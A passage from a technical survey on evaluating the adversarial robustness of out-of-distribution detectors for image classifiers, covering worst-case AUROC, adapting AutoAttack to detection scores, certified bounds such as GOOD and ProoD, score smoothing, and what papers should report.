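|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| ID→OOD | 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| OOD→ID | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.85 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
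| Both | 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

After the OOD→ID attack, the only correct pair left is 0.9 against 0.85. Lowering the ID scores as well removes it.

As with robust accuracy, an attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case AUROC.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, deliberately define worst-case AUROC by attacking only OOD images. They say that some small changes make an ID image so atypical that a detector should arguably reject it, and that robustness around ID images reduces accuracy. Their figures therefore don't measure how a detector handles ID→OOD attacks.

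A detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 under every attack, because each pair of an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution image is a tie, and each tie counts as half. If a detector's worst-case AUROC is below 0.5, it ranks images worse under that attack than a detector that ignores its input.

Ties can also make a broken detector look better than it is. If an attack raises the confidence on every OOD image until it rounds to exactly 1, and most familiar images also round to 1, AUROC stays near 0.5 although hardly any threshold could separate them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein therefore suggest a conservative AUROC that gives ties no credit in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). A constant score gets 0 on this measure, but a score drawn at random for each image still gets about 0.5, and an attacker can't influence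 either one.

### How far published detectors fell

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) argues that developers had not tested supposedly robust detectors rigorously enough. Some had used perturbation budgets as small as 1/255 or hadn't attacked familiar images. Others had measured detection after attacking the classifier instead of the detection score.

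Attacking the classifier is a poor test of the detector. The defence OSAD combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the network's features. An attack on its predicted labels reduced accuracy to 41.9%, but AUROC was still 0.813. When the attack instead lowered the detection scores of familiar images, AUROC fell to 0.544, while 77.7% of the labels stayed correct.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then used PGD to attack the scores of many detectors directly, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They attacked familiar images alone, unfamiliar images alone, and both together. The table shows some results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over eight OOD datasets, including digits, scenes, birds and flowers.

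| Network and score | Unaltered | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| OpenGAN, discriminator on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Adversarial training, maximum softmax probability | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
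| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The Mahalanobis score measures how close an image's features are to the nearest class average, accounting for how much the features normally vary. OpenMax recalibrates the logits with a statistical model fitted to each class. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy. ALOE extends adversarial training to a set of outliers, training the network to give them uniform probabilities even under attack.

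The best detector on unaltered images, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, went from almost perfect separation to none under attack. Half the budget did nearly as much damage, with an AUROC of 0.004 when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked at 4/255. The transformer's Mahalanobis score is more vulnerable to changes in familiar images, perhaps because almost any large movement of the features takes them away from a class average. Its softmax score is more vulnerable to changes in unfamiliar images, since the attacker only has to raise the probability of any one of the ten classes to make an image look familiar.

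Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, that's true of every earlier detector they tested when the attacker alters both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. The conclusion is less clear when the attacker alters only one kind, because HAT and several other adversarially trained networks stayed above 0.5. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider these one-sided attacks more realistic. Altering both kinds effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and they included such attacks mainly to show how far the scores can move.

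A low attacked AUROC may also matter less if attacks are rare. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs with and without the attack, as it is for pooled test sets. The transformer with the softmax score has an AUROC of 0.975 on unaltered images and 0.172 under the OOD→ID attack, so its overall AUROC would stay above 0.5 until attackers altered about 59% of the unfamiliar images.

The attack on the earlier detectors was weak by current standards, with 10 PGD steps from a single random start. The finding that they fail still holds, because a stronger attack could only lower their scores further, but the figures above 0.5 are less trustworthy than those below.

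The last row shows ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator), the defense the study proposes. It removes the last layer of a HAT network and passes the features to a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether an image is in-distribution. During training, PGD perturbs both the CIFAR-10 images and an auxiliary set of food photographs. A generator also produces artificial OOD features, so that the discriminator learns from more varied outliers than the food photographs provide. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack these features because doing so made the detector less robust.

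ATD depends on HAT's robust features. When an ordinary network replaced HAT, AUROC under attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images fell from 0.693 to 0.029. ATD was also tested against a stronger attack than the other methods, with 100 PGD steps, and AutoAttack lowered its scores only slightly further. However, ATD was trained with the same norm and budget used in the test, so these results may not carry over to other threat models.

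### Why weak attacks flatter a detector

An attack can fail on an OOD image because the logits are constant near that image. If all the ReLUs in one layer have negative inputs, the whole layer outputs zeros. Small changes to the image then don't change the logits, so the gradient is exactly zero.

Suppose a layer has two units with inputs of −0.4 and −0.1. A slight change to one pixel might raise these to −0.39 and −0.09, but both outputs would still be zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. A larger change that brought the second input above zero would give PGD a gradient again, but PGD won't find that change unless it starts close to it.

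Bitterwolf and colleagues consider flat regions a greater problem for detectors than for classifiers. An accurate network is unlikely to be flat throughout the ball around a familiar image, because its logits have to vary with the image's content. Nothing prevents the network from being flat around an unfamiliar image, and training for low confidence on outliers encourages this. A single attack from the original image may therefore stop immediately and make the detector appear robust.

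They therefore ran Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts, using the network's confidence as the goal. Restarts alone weren't enough for classifiers of handwritten digits, for which the budget was 0.3 of the full brightness range. Random starting points in such a large ball often landed in flat regions. So they added several other starting points:

- Images within 0.01 of the original, where the gradient might still be usable.
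- A version with as much contrast as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel value of 0.8 goes up to 1 and a value of 0.5 goes down to 0.2.
- The most successful altered images from attacks on the other networks in the comparison.

The result for each image was the highest confidence that any attack reached. The images borrowed from other networks mattered most for CEDA, a training method very similar to outlier exposure. Without them, CEDA looked much more robust than it was.

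In their later work, Meinke and colleagues also started PGD from a reduced-contrast version of the image and added Square Attack. With this broader set of attacks, they found that two defences, ATOM and ACET, were much less robust than an earlier paper had claimed. Both defences train on attacked outliers, and ACET is also one of the networks compared below.

### Guaranteed AUROC from interval bounds

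Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own attacked AUROCs may still be too high, so they also compute a lower bound. Interval bound propagation, described earlier for certifying labels, can limit the confidence as well. Let $u_{kl}$ be an upper bound on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere in the ball, with $u_{kk}=0$. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k \hat p_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

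Suppose there are three classes, and the first class's logit can exceed the second's by at most 1 and the third's by at most 0.5 for any image in the ball. The first class's probability is then at most $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.51, throughout the ball. The same calculation gives a limit for each of the other two classes, and the confidence can't exceed the largest of the three limits.

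These limits then replace the OOD scores in the AUROC calculation. No attack within the ball can raise the scores above them, so the resulting guaranteed AUROC can't be higher than the worst-case AUROC. The worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed and attacked values.

The bounds are usually useless for a network that wasn't trained with them. Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, GOOD, minimises the upper bound on confidence for a large set of outliers. Some of these outliers show CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on them would also lower confidence on familiar images. GOOD can therefore minimise the bound for only a chosen percentage of the outliers, those with the lowest bounds, and train on the unaltered versions of the rest.

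The next table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. All are about 90% accurate. The attacker may alter only the OOD images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

| Training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
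| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, 95% of outliers | 0.803 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Every GOOD network in the table has a higher guaranteed AUROC than outlier exposure has under attack, so GOOD is provably more robust here. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the 80% version the best compromise, but its worst-case AUROC is at most 0.482, which is below that of a constant score. Only the last two networks are certain to beat a constant score, and they do noticeably worse on unaltered images than an ordinarily trained network.

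ACET's guarantee of 0 only reflects loose interval bounds, so its true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745. Results from Meinke and colleagues give some reason to doubt the higher end of that range. They trained an ACET network with a different architecture and other outliers, and its AUROC on the same pair of datasets fell to 0.040 under attack. They found that the method sometimes produces almost no robustness.

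Guarantees are much stronger when the two kinds of image are easier to tell apart. A GOOD network trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 images, even with an attack budget three times as large, and its accuracy was 96.3%. Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images reduces accuracy less than certifying labels does, probably because the network's output only has to be flat around images that don't belong to any of its classes.

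GOOD needs shallow networks to keep its bounds tight, which limits its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues avoid this in ProoD by certifying only a small separate discriminator. It estimates the probability $\hat p(i \mid x)$ that an image is in-distribution, and ProoD mixes the classifier's output with a uniform distribution accordingly:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x, i)\,\hat p(i \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \hat p(i \mid x)\right)$$

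If interval bounds show that $\hat p(i \mid x)$ can't exceed 0.3 anywhere in the ball, then with ten classes the confidence can't exceed $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$, even if the attacker can make the classifier output anything. The classifier can therefore be any network, and ProoD reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, its AUROC was 0.983 on unaltered images and 0.541 under attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 0.533.

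The last two figures are so close together that a stronger attack could hardly change the result, and both are only just above 0.5. Meinke and colleagues found no useful guarantee for FPR95 with ProoD or any other method they compared.

### Smoothing the score

Interval bounds require special training. Smoothing can start from any finished classifier, by adding random noise to many copies of an image and combining the outputs. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, average the class probabilities over the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the highest average probability is $p > 1/2$, they prove that no $\ell_2$ change smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can raise it above

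$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $p = 0.6$, the limit is 0.80 for changes up to a size of 0.03, far below the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. At $p = 0.8$ the formula gives 1.47, which is no limit at all on a probability.

Franco and colleagues' method, DISTRO, has a guaranteed $\ell_2$ AUROC of 0.890 on CIFAR-10, but this isn't a lower bound on worst-case AUROC as defined above. They use the upper limit for in-distribution images as well as OOD ones, let the size of the change vary from image to image, and give a score of 0 to any image they can't certify. An attacker might well raise the score of an uncertified OOD image above 0. The calculation also needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and the result holds only with high probability and only for the smoothed classifier. DISTRO's $\ell_\infty$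 guarantee, 0.595 at a budget of 0.01, comes from a ProoD discriminator.

A median is less sensitive to extreme values than an average, and *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can be certified even when the score has no known limits. ROSS (Stoica and colleagues, May 2026), the newest smoothing method for detectors, builds on this idea but doesn't compute a certificate, and the evidence for its robustness comes entirely from attacks.

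ROSS computes an existing score, such as GEN, on 25 noisy copies of the image. It takes the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, which measures how much the scores vary. Scores tend to vary more around unfamiliar images, so ROSS gives a bonus for stability, but only if the median is above the threshold $s$ that 95% of familiar images pass:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(s, m) + \max(0,\, m - s)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

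With $s = 0.6$, $m = 0.8$ and the default $\lambda = 0.05$, the final score is 1.0 if $d$ is 0.05 and 0.85 if $d$ is 0.2. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps a final score of 0.5, however stable its scores are. Without this condition, ROSS would also raise low but steady scores for unfamiliar images.

More noise makes ROSS more robust up to a point, but it also makes detection on unaltered images worse. These AUROCs are for GEN with ROSS on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with attacks at 8/255:

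| Noise, $\sigma$ | Unaltered | ID→OOD | OOD→ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues use a noise level of 0.1. Under the OOD→ID attack, GEN alone had an AUROC of 0.035. ROSS's 0.543 is a large improvement, but it's only slightly better than the 0.5 a constant score would get. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ROSS reached 0.439, which is worse than a constant score. The extra computing is modest because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together, and the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds in their test.

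Even these figures may be too high, because the attacks targeted GEN rather than ROSS, the score the detector uses. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, averaging gradients over the noise, and found this about three points weaker than attacking GEN. However, they used only five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255 in that test.

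## Adapting AutoAttack to a detector

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked most detectors with 10 PGD steps, while Bitterwolf and colleagues used Auto-PGD with 500 steps and several kinds of starting point, so their AUROCs under attack are hard to compare. AutoAttack solved a similar problem for robust accuracy by fixing the attack settings, but its standard version can't test a detector.

AutoAttack skips images that the network already misclassifies and stops attacking an image once its predicted label changes. Every label is wrong for an OOD image such as a picture of an apple, so AutoAttack would count the image as broken without attacking it.

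Using the network's own prediction as the correct label doesn't help. If the network classifies an apple as a frog, AutoAttack will search for a change to the image that changes this label, so it will lower the probability of "frog". An attacker who wants the detector to accept the apple needs a high probability for some class. At the point where the label changes, the two leading classes have equal probabilities, so the maximum softmax probability can be at most 0.5.

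In-distribution images have correct labels, so an attack can try to make the classifier mislabel them, but this barely tests the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD this way, accuracy fell to 62.2%, but AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.918. Attacking the detection score instead lowered AUROC to 0.837 and left accuracy at 84.7%.

### A new objective for the four attacks

The adapted version gives every attack the same objective, which depends on the detection score $S$ instead of the label. For an altered version $x'$ of an image $x$, it is

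$$G(x') = \begin{cases} S(x') & \text{if } x \text{ is OOD} \\ -S(x') & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \end{cases}$$

and the attacker tries to make $G$ as large as possible.

Auto-PGD needs the least change. Its step-size rule depends only on how the objective has changed so far, so it works with any differentiable score, and it already tracks the best point found. The tester should still choose carefully which form of the score to attack. Applying an increasing function to a score preserves the order of the images, and therefore the AUROC, but can change the gradient greatly. Suppose a detector converts a single logit to a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At a logit of 20, the probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient computed through the sigmoid is zero. An ID→OOD attack on the probability would then have no gradient to follow, while an attack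 on the logit would work normally.

The DLR loss is harder to adapt. Its untargeted form needs at least three logits and its targeted form at least four, but a detector that only chooses between ID and OOD has at most two. The tester can instead maximise the difference between the two logits, in whichever direction the attack requires. This difference doesn't saturate, and multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the sign of its gradient. If the tester removes the DLR attacks and keeps only cross-entropy, gradients can vanish, which is the problem DLR was designed to avoid.

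A ten-class network with a post-hoc score has enough logits for the DLR loss, but that loss measures how close the predicted label is to changing, which may have little to do with the score.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) left out the DLR attacks in *RODEO* because those attacks need at least three outputs. Their detector, also called RODEO, uses adversarial training on familiar images and on outliers from an image generator. It has one output for each familiar class and one for outliers. With a single familiar class, it has two outputs, too few for DLR. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, it has eleven, and the correct label for an OOD image is the outlier class. AutoAttack could then run unchanged on the OOD images, but it would only test whether the outlier class keeps the highest logit. On the ID images, it would count changing the prediction from cat to dog as a success, even though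 the detector still accepts the image.

FAB looks for the nearest point on a boundary, and a detector has a boundary only once someone has fixed the threshold $\tau$. The estimated distance to it is

$$d = \frac{|S(x) - \tau|}{\|\nabla_x S(x)\|_q}$$

If an OOD image scores 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and the gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 15, the distance is 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, which is within the usual budget of 8. A different threshold would need a new run. FAB also stays close to the boundary, so the score it returns is a poor measure of how far an attacker could have moved the score. On a detector with two logits, unmodified FAB uses the boundary where they are equal, which usually isn't the threshold that 95% of ID images pass.

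Square Attack uses only the score, so it also works on scores that have no useful gradient, such as those computed with rounding. It may also escape a flat region around an OOD image, because its initial stripes change almost every pixel value by the full budget.

An adapted run can easily be much weaker than the original. Nine of standard AutoAttack's ten Auto-PGD runs use targeted DLR, so deleting the DLR attacks leaves only one. It makes sense to use the saved computing time for more Auto-PGD runs from different starting points, especially for OOD images.

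### The adapted run

The pseudocode below has two modes. Threshold mode checks whether an attacker can move an image's score across $\tau$, and full mode pushes the score as far as possible.

```
Input: score S (higher = more familiar), ID and OOD images,
       norm and budget ε, mode, threshold τ (threshold mode only)

for each image x that the attacker may alter:
    sign = +1 if x is OOD, -1 if x is ID
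    G(v) = sign * S(v)
    best = x

    attacks = [Auto-PGD on G, starting from x,
               Auto-PGD on G, from several other starting points]
    if mode is "threshold":
        add FAB with the boundary S = τ
    add Square Attack on G

    for each attack in attacks:
        if mode is "threshold" and best is on the wrong side of τ:
            leave this loop
        v = result of the attack on x
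        if v is within the budget and G(v) > G(best):
            best = v

    final[x] = S(best)

for every other image x:
    final[x] = S(x)

threshold mode: report the share of OOD images with final ≥ τ
                and the share of ID images with final < τ
full mode:      compute AUROC from the final scores
```

Threshold mode works much like the original AutoAttack, except that an attack succeeds when the score crosses the threshold. For $n$ OOD images, the share that an attacker can get accepted is

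$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a \mathbf{1}\left[S(x_i^a) \ge \tau\right]$$

where $x_i^a$ is the version of image $i$ that attack $a$ returns, and $a$ also covers the unaltered image. If $\tau$ is the threshold that 95% of ID images pass, this is FPR95 under attack.

Stopping an attack at the detector's threshold can make AUROC look too high. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, and the threshold is 0.6. An attack raises an OOD image's score from 0.3 to 0.61 and stops because the detector now accepts the image. Every ID image still scores higher, so AUROC is 1, although FPR95 is 100%. If the attack had continued and reached 0.95, AUROC would be 0.

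For AUROC, every attack therefore has to run on every image, since a later attack may push the score further. Each OOD image then gets its highest score from any attack, and each ID image its lowest. The tester has to combine the scores before computing AUROC. Computing a separate AUROC for each attack and reporting the lowest is easier, but it understates the damage. In this example, the ID images score 0.8 and 0.6, and each attack succeeds on a different OOD image:

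| Scores used | First OOD image | Second OOD image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Higher score for each image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When the attacker also alters ID images, FPR95 depends on whether the tester recomputes the threshold. Suppose an attack lowers the three ID scores from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and an unaltered OOD image scores 0.45. If the threshold stays at 0.65, the detector rejects two ID images and the OOD image. If the tester recomputes the threshold so that all the attacked ID images pass, it drops to 0.4 and the OOD image passes too. Keeping the original threshold is more realistic, because a deployed system normally uses one set in advance, but the tester then needs to report a separate figure for the rejected ID images.

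### Detectors of altered images

Another line of research also combines several attacks on each image, but its detectors try to flag images that someone has altered, whether or not the images show a familiar class. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes MEAD, an evaluation framework for such detectors. The tester alters each image with several attacks and loss functions and discards the versions that fail to fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for the image only if it flags all the remaining versions.

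For example, suppose five attacks run on an image and four of them change the classifier's label for it. If the detector flags three of those four, MEAD counts the image as a failure because, as in AutoAttack, one successful attack is enough. Averaging over those four attacks would instead give the detector 75%.

MEAD's attacks target the classifier and use no knowledge of the detector. Granese and colleagues argue that such a combination may do as much damage as an adaptive attack while needing much less information. Discarding images by their label would make no sense in an OOD test, though, where an altered apple is a success for the attacker if the detector accepts it as anything at all. But one of MEAD's loss functions could be useful there:

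$$1 - \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k(x)^2}$$

This loss needs no label, and it is 0 when one class has all the probability. An attacker can raise it to make a familiar image look unfamiliar, or lower it to make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) proposes a defence that combines existing detectors and weights them separately for each image. It minimises the worst-case loss over the available attacks, provided that at least one detector is effective against each attack.

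### Published results for ATD, RODEO and AROS

The developers of ATD, RODEO and AROS each tested their own detector with AutoAttack. AROS, from *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, passes the features of an adversarially trained network through a Neural ODE layer and is trained to make small disturbances in the features die out. The last two rows of the table are retests of ATD and RODEO from the AROS paper. All figures are AUROCs under attacks on both ID and OOD images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

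| Detector | ID data | OOD data | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | CIFAR-10 | 8 datasets | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.688 | – |
| ATD | CIFAR-100 | 8 datasets | 0.877 | 0.553 | 0.545 | – |
| RODEO | One CIFAR-10 class | The other nine | 0.874 | 0.702 | 0.693 | 0.705 |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 | 9 datasets | 0.932 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.688 |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.764 |
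| AROS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| ATD, retested | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.348 |
| RODEO, retested | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.359 | 0.323 |

The choice of OOD images affects these results far more than the choice of attack. ATD's AUROC under AutoAttack is 0.688 averaged over eight datasets but 0.362 against CIFAR-100 alone. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack never changes a result in the table by more than 0.02.

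This small difference doesn't prove that the detectors would withstand a stronger attack. The PGD attack on RODEO and AROS took 1,000 gradient steps from each of ten starting points, far more than standard AutoAttack takes. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested RODEO on eleven datasets in the one-class setting, where one class is familiar and the rest are outliers. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on five of them. The largest gap was on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where the AUROC was 0.768 under AutoAttack and 0.735 under PGD. This could be because AutoAttack took fewer gradient steps, or because the run stopped as soon as an image crossed a boundary. Either way, it would be better to include the PGD images when taking the worst case for each image.

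Replacing PGD with AutoAttack made more difference for some weaker detectors in the same study. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of DeepSVDD, a one-class detector, was 0.224 under PGD and 0.097 under AutoAttack. On brain scans, PrincipaLS fell from 0.329 to 0.178.

It is also unclear how closely these runs matched Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. The AROS paper describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of six attacks, but the standard version has four. Six matches the plus version, which adds untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB. The AROS tests left out both DLR attacks, which leaves Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, two forms of FAB and Square Attack. When the only classes are ID and OOD, both forms of FAB move toward the same boundary, so only three distinct attacks remain. For ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe four attacks but don't explain how the DLR loss applies to a discriminator with a single output.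 They ran the attacks in sequence on each batch and kept the one that raised the loss most, which is the right rule for AUROC if they chose separately for each image.

The software can also change the strength of the attack. The AROS tests used the Torchattacks library, whose Auto-PGD takes 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in Croce and Hein's version. The library's Auto-PGD also offers only cross-entropy and DLR as losses. With two outputs, cross-entropy increases exactly when the score moves in the attacker's direction, so it is a reasonable substitute until rounding error becomes significant. But if the tests kept the default of 10 steps, the attack would be much weaker.

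Adaptive AutoAttack is a separate method and, despite its name, isn't designed for a particular defence. It searches for better starting directions and concentrates its iterations on the images that seem easiest to break. This saves time when it only matters whether an image crosses a boundary. It is less suited to AUROC, because an image that the attack stops working on early keeps a score that further steps might have changed. Adaptive AutoAttack was the strongest attack on AROS, but on RODEO in the one-class CIFAR-10 test it was slightly weaker than both PGD and AutoAttack.

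AROS has the best AUROC under attack in the table, but its Neural ODE layer may make that result unreliable. AutoAttack overestimated the accuracy of a RobustBench entry with a similar component by about seven points. AROS also kept a surprisingly high AUROC of 0.567 under PGD when an ordinary network replaced its adversarially trained one, while the same replacement brought ATD down to 0.029. Attacks can move an ordinary network's features a long way, and it's hard to see how a later layer could reliably undo that. Misleading gradients in the Neural ODE layer would be a simpler explanation. Square Attack doesn't rely on gradients, but it didn't reveal the problem in the RobustBench entry either.

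The AROS tests also included three transfer attacks, which use other networks to alter the images. At a budget of 16/255 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC was at least 0.823 under these attacks but 0.703 under PGD, so the transfer attacks were too weak to settle the question. A better test would alter the images using only the network in front of the Neural ODE layer, with a simple score on its features, and then run the full detector on them. Attackers used much the same approach to lower the RobustBench entry's figure.

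### What a paper should disclose

"AUROC under AutoAttack" could therefore mean several different tests. For readers to compare such a figure with one from another paper, the authors need to report:

- The exact score they attacked, including whether it was a probability or a logit, and how the attack computed gradients through it.
- Whether they altered ID images, OOD images or both, with the norm, the budget and a separate result for each OOD dataset.
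- Which attacks they ran, what replaced the DLR loss, and the number of iterations, restarts and queries. If they used a library, its name and version matter too, because the defaults differ.
- Whether each attack stopped at a threshold or ran to the end. For FPR95, they should also report the threshold and whether they set it before or after the attack.
- Whether they took the worst score for each image over all attacks, or computed an AUROC for each attack and reported the lowest.

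If papers published every image's final score from before and after each attack, readers could answer most of these questions and include a new attack in the worst-case result without rerunning the old ones.

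## Combining the two tests for one model

A paper can report a correct robust accuracy and a correct AUROC under attack, but the two numbers may not describe any single system that could be deployed. They may come from different networks, or from one network with a different threshold for each test. Even when they come from the same system, the two averages don't show whether the two kinds of failure occur on the same images.

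### One fixed system, tested in order

The tester evaluates a single system, from the raw image to the final decision:

1. Freeze the network's weights, the preprocessing and the formula for the detection score $S$.
2. Choose the temperature and the threshold $\tau$ on validation images that play no part in the later tests.
3. Measure clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack.
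4. Measure AUROC and FPR95 on unaltered images, separately for each OOD dataset.
5. Attack the detection score with the adapted attack, first on ID images and then on OOD images. The result for attacks on both kinds needs no new run, because it combines the attacked scores from the first two.
6. Run an attack that looks for a wrong label and a high detection score in the same altered image.
7. Save each image's predicted label and detection score from before and after every attack.

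Both tests must use the same weights. Otherwise, a table could combine the 70.4% robust accuracy of Augustin and colleagues' adversarially trained network with the 0.965 AUROC of their outlier-exposure network, although neither network comes close to both figures. Fine-tuning a network for detection after running AutoAttack causes the same problem but is harder to notice.

The temperature has to stay fixed too, because changing it can change which images the detector rejects.

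*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) sets the threshold on the last 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, measures clean error on the other 9,000 and attacks the first 1,000 of those. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split. With only 1,000 attacked images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

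Both papers set the threshold using only the unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Stutz and colleagues let it reject 1% of them, and Chen and colleagues let it reject 5% on CIFAR-10. The threshold rejects a larger share of all unaltered images, because mislabelled images tend to have low confidence. One of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks rejected 13.0% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. FPR95 instead uses a threshold that 95% of all ID images pass, so researchers need to specify which rule they followed.

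To combine results for individual images, the tester must use the same norm, budget and test images for every attack. If AutoAttack uses 8/255 and the detection attack only 4/255, the detector might still reject a version of an image changed by 6/255, even though the image survived both attacks. The budget must also apply to the pixel values before preprocessing. If preprocessing divides them by 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes 32/255, so an attacker limited to 8/255 after preprocessing has only a quarter of the intended budget.

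The attacks can't be matched exactly in strength because they have different goals, so a paper should state each attack's strength and how it combined the results. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.948 for its CIFAR-10 detector, averaged over unaltered images and five attacks of 10 steps each. Taking the worst score for each image could only lower this figure.

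### Counting failures image by image

Suppose that AutoAttack breaks 30 of 100 ID images, and an ID→OOD attack gets the detector to reject 40 of the same 100. The separate results are 70% and 60%. The share of images that survive both attacks depends on how far the two groups of failures overlap:

| Images that fail both tests | Images that fail at least one | Images that survive both |
|---|---|---|
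| 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 58 | 42 |
| 0 | 70 | 30 |

In general, if the two failure rates are $a$ and $b$, the share of images that pass both tests is between $\max(0,\,1-a-b)$ and $1-\max(a,b)$. The middle row shows the share expected if the failures were independent. The real overlap is probably larger, since images close to a decision boundary often also have low confidence. Measuring the overlap requires per-image records, and saving them takes almost no extra resources.

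The records also let a tester take the worst result for each image across many attacks. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks, with 84 restarts in total, on a network trained with their own method, using the SVHN house-number images. The most successful single run produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image raised it to 39.1%. Reporting only the most successful run would have made their method look much better than it was. For an adversarially trained network, the same change raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

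For OOD images, only acceptance counts, at the same threshold as for the ID images.

### Is rejecting an altered image a failure?

The count above treats every rejection of an ID image as a failure. Many researchers instead consider it a success when the detector rejects an altered image, reasoning that the system has avoided a wrong answer and that a person or a backup system can take over.

Chen and colleagues object that rejection often has a downside. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, it may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to step in. An attacker who can cause such rejections at will can put the system out of service. Li and colleagues also call treating altered ID images as OOD an error, because it causes many unnecessary alarms.

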